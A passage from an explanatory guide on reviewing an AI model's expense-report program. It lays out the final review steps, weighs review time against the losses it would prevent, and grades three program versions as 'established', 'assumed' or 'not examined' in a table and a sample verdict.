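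5. **Require a proof for the parts where a wrong result would be expensive.** Somebody has to review the specification behind each proof, and the reading will have shown which parts deserve it. A proof of code that is still changing would have to be redone.
6. **Check that the approved code is the code that runs.** This comes last because any later edit produces a different file.

If a step leads to a change in the code, the new version goes back to step 3, or to step 2 if the change gives the program access to something new.

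Few office scripts justify all six steps. To decide whether a step is worthwhile, the employer can compare the time it takes with the loss it would prevent. Reading the two classes and the launcher of the capability version would take three hours at the pace of the Pvote review. If a fault there would take 200 hours to fix, and the reader catches 60% of such faults, the reading saves an average of 120 hours when there is a fault. The reading is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 2.5%. The first two steps are nearly always worth taking, because they consist mostly of instructions to the assistant.

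### The verdict on the expense program

A verdict of "approved" or "no problems found" doesn't tell the employer which questions the reviewer answered. It is more useful to give each question one of three marks:

- *Established* means that the reviewer has a witness, or an argument that covers every case, and that someone else can check it.
- *Assumed* means that the answer depends on something the reviewer did not check.
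- *Not examined* means that nobody used a method that could answer the question.

The table gives a verdict on each of three versions of the expense program. The first is the original listing. The second combines the loop-free rule, which the assistant wrote, with the fixed program that calls it. The third is in a language that enforces the object-capability rules, and its launcher blocks saving the report on a network drive or in the claims folder. The reviewer has read the launcher and the two classes, but not the function the assistant wrote.

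| Question | Unrestricted Python | Loop-free rule in a fixed program | Capability language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can it send data off the machine? | Established: yes, because it can use Python's network tools | Established for the rule: no. Assumed for the fixed program | Established: no |
| 2. Can it change any file but the report? | Established: yes, for example through a link named `report.csv` | Established for the rule: no. Assumed for the fixed program | Established: no |
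| 3. Does it always finish? | Established: yes for ordinary files. Assumed: the folder contains nothing else | Established for the rule: yes. Assumed for the fixed program | Not examined |
| 4. Is every total right on every input? | Established: no, because a second run doubles Ana's total | Not examined, except that a solver established that the rule treats all employees alike | Not examined |

A reviewer can't compare programs by counting the entries marked "established". The Python version has the most, although it is the worst of the three. Its answers to questions 1, 2 and 4 are the ones the employer didn't want, and each took only one example to prove.

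In the loop-free version, one careful review of the fixed program could turn most of the assumptions into established answers, which would still hold when the assistant writes a new rule. In the capability version, someone could probably answer question 3 in a few minutes by reading the assistant's function, which has only two loops, but they would need a specification to answer question 4.

The reviewer should also record how each answer was reached, because a reader can overlook something in fifteen lines that a solver would not overlook in a formula. For the capability version, the written verdict might be:

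> This verdict applies to the program file and settings whose hashes are attached. The program cannot send data off the machine or change any file but the report. Two people separately concluded this by reading the launcher and the two classes. They assumed that the compiler, the standard library and the operating system work as documented. Nobody checked whether the program always finishes or whether its totals are right, so an accountant should compare the totals with the claims before anyone pays them. The verdict lapses if anyone changes the launcher, either class, the settings or the compiler.

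If an AI reviewer also read the assistant's function and made no comments, that is worth recording, along with the reviewer's catch rate on similar inserted faults ("found 20 of 30"). Question 4 should still stay marked "not examined", because a lack of comments is not an argument that covers every folder of claims.
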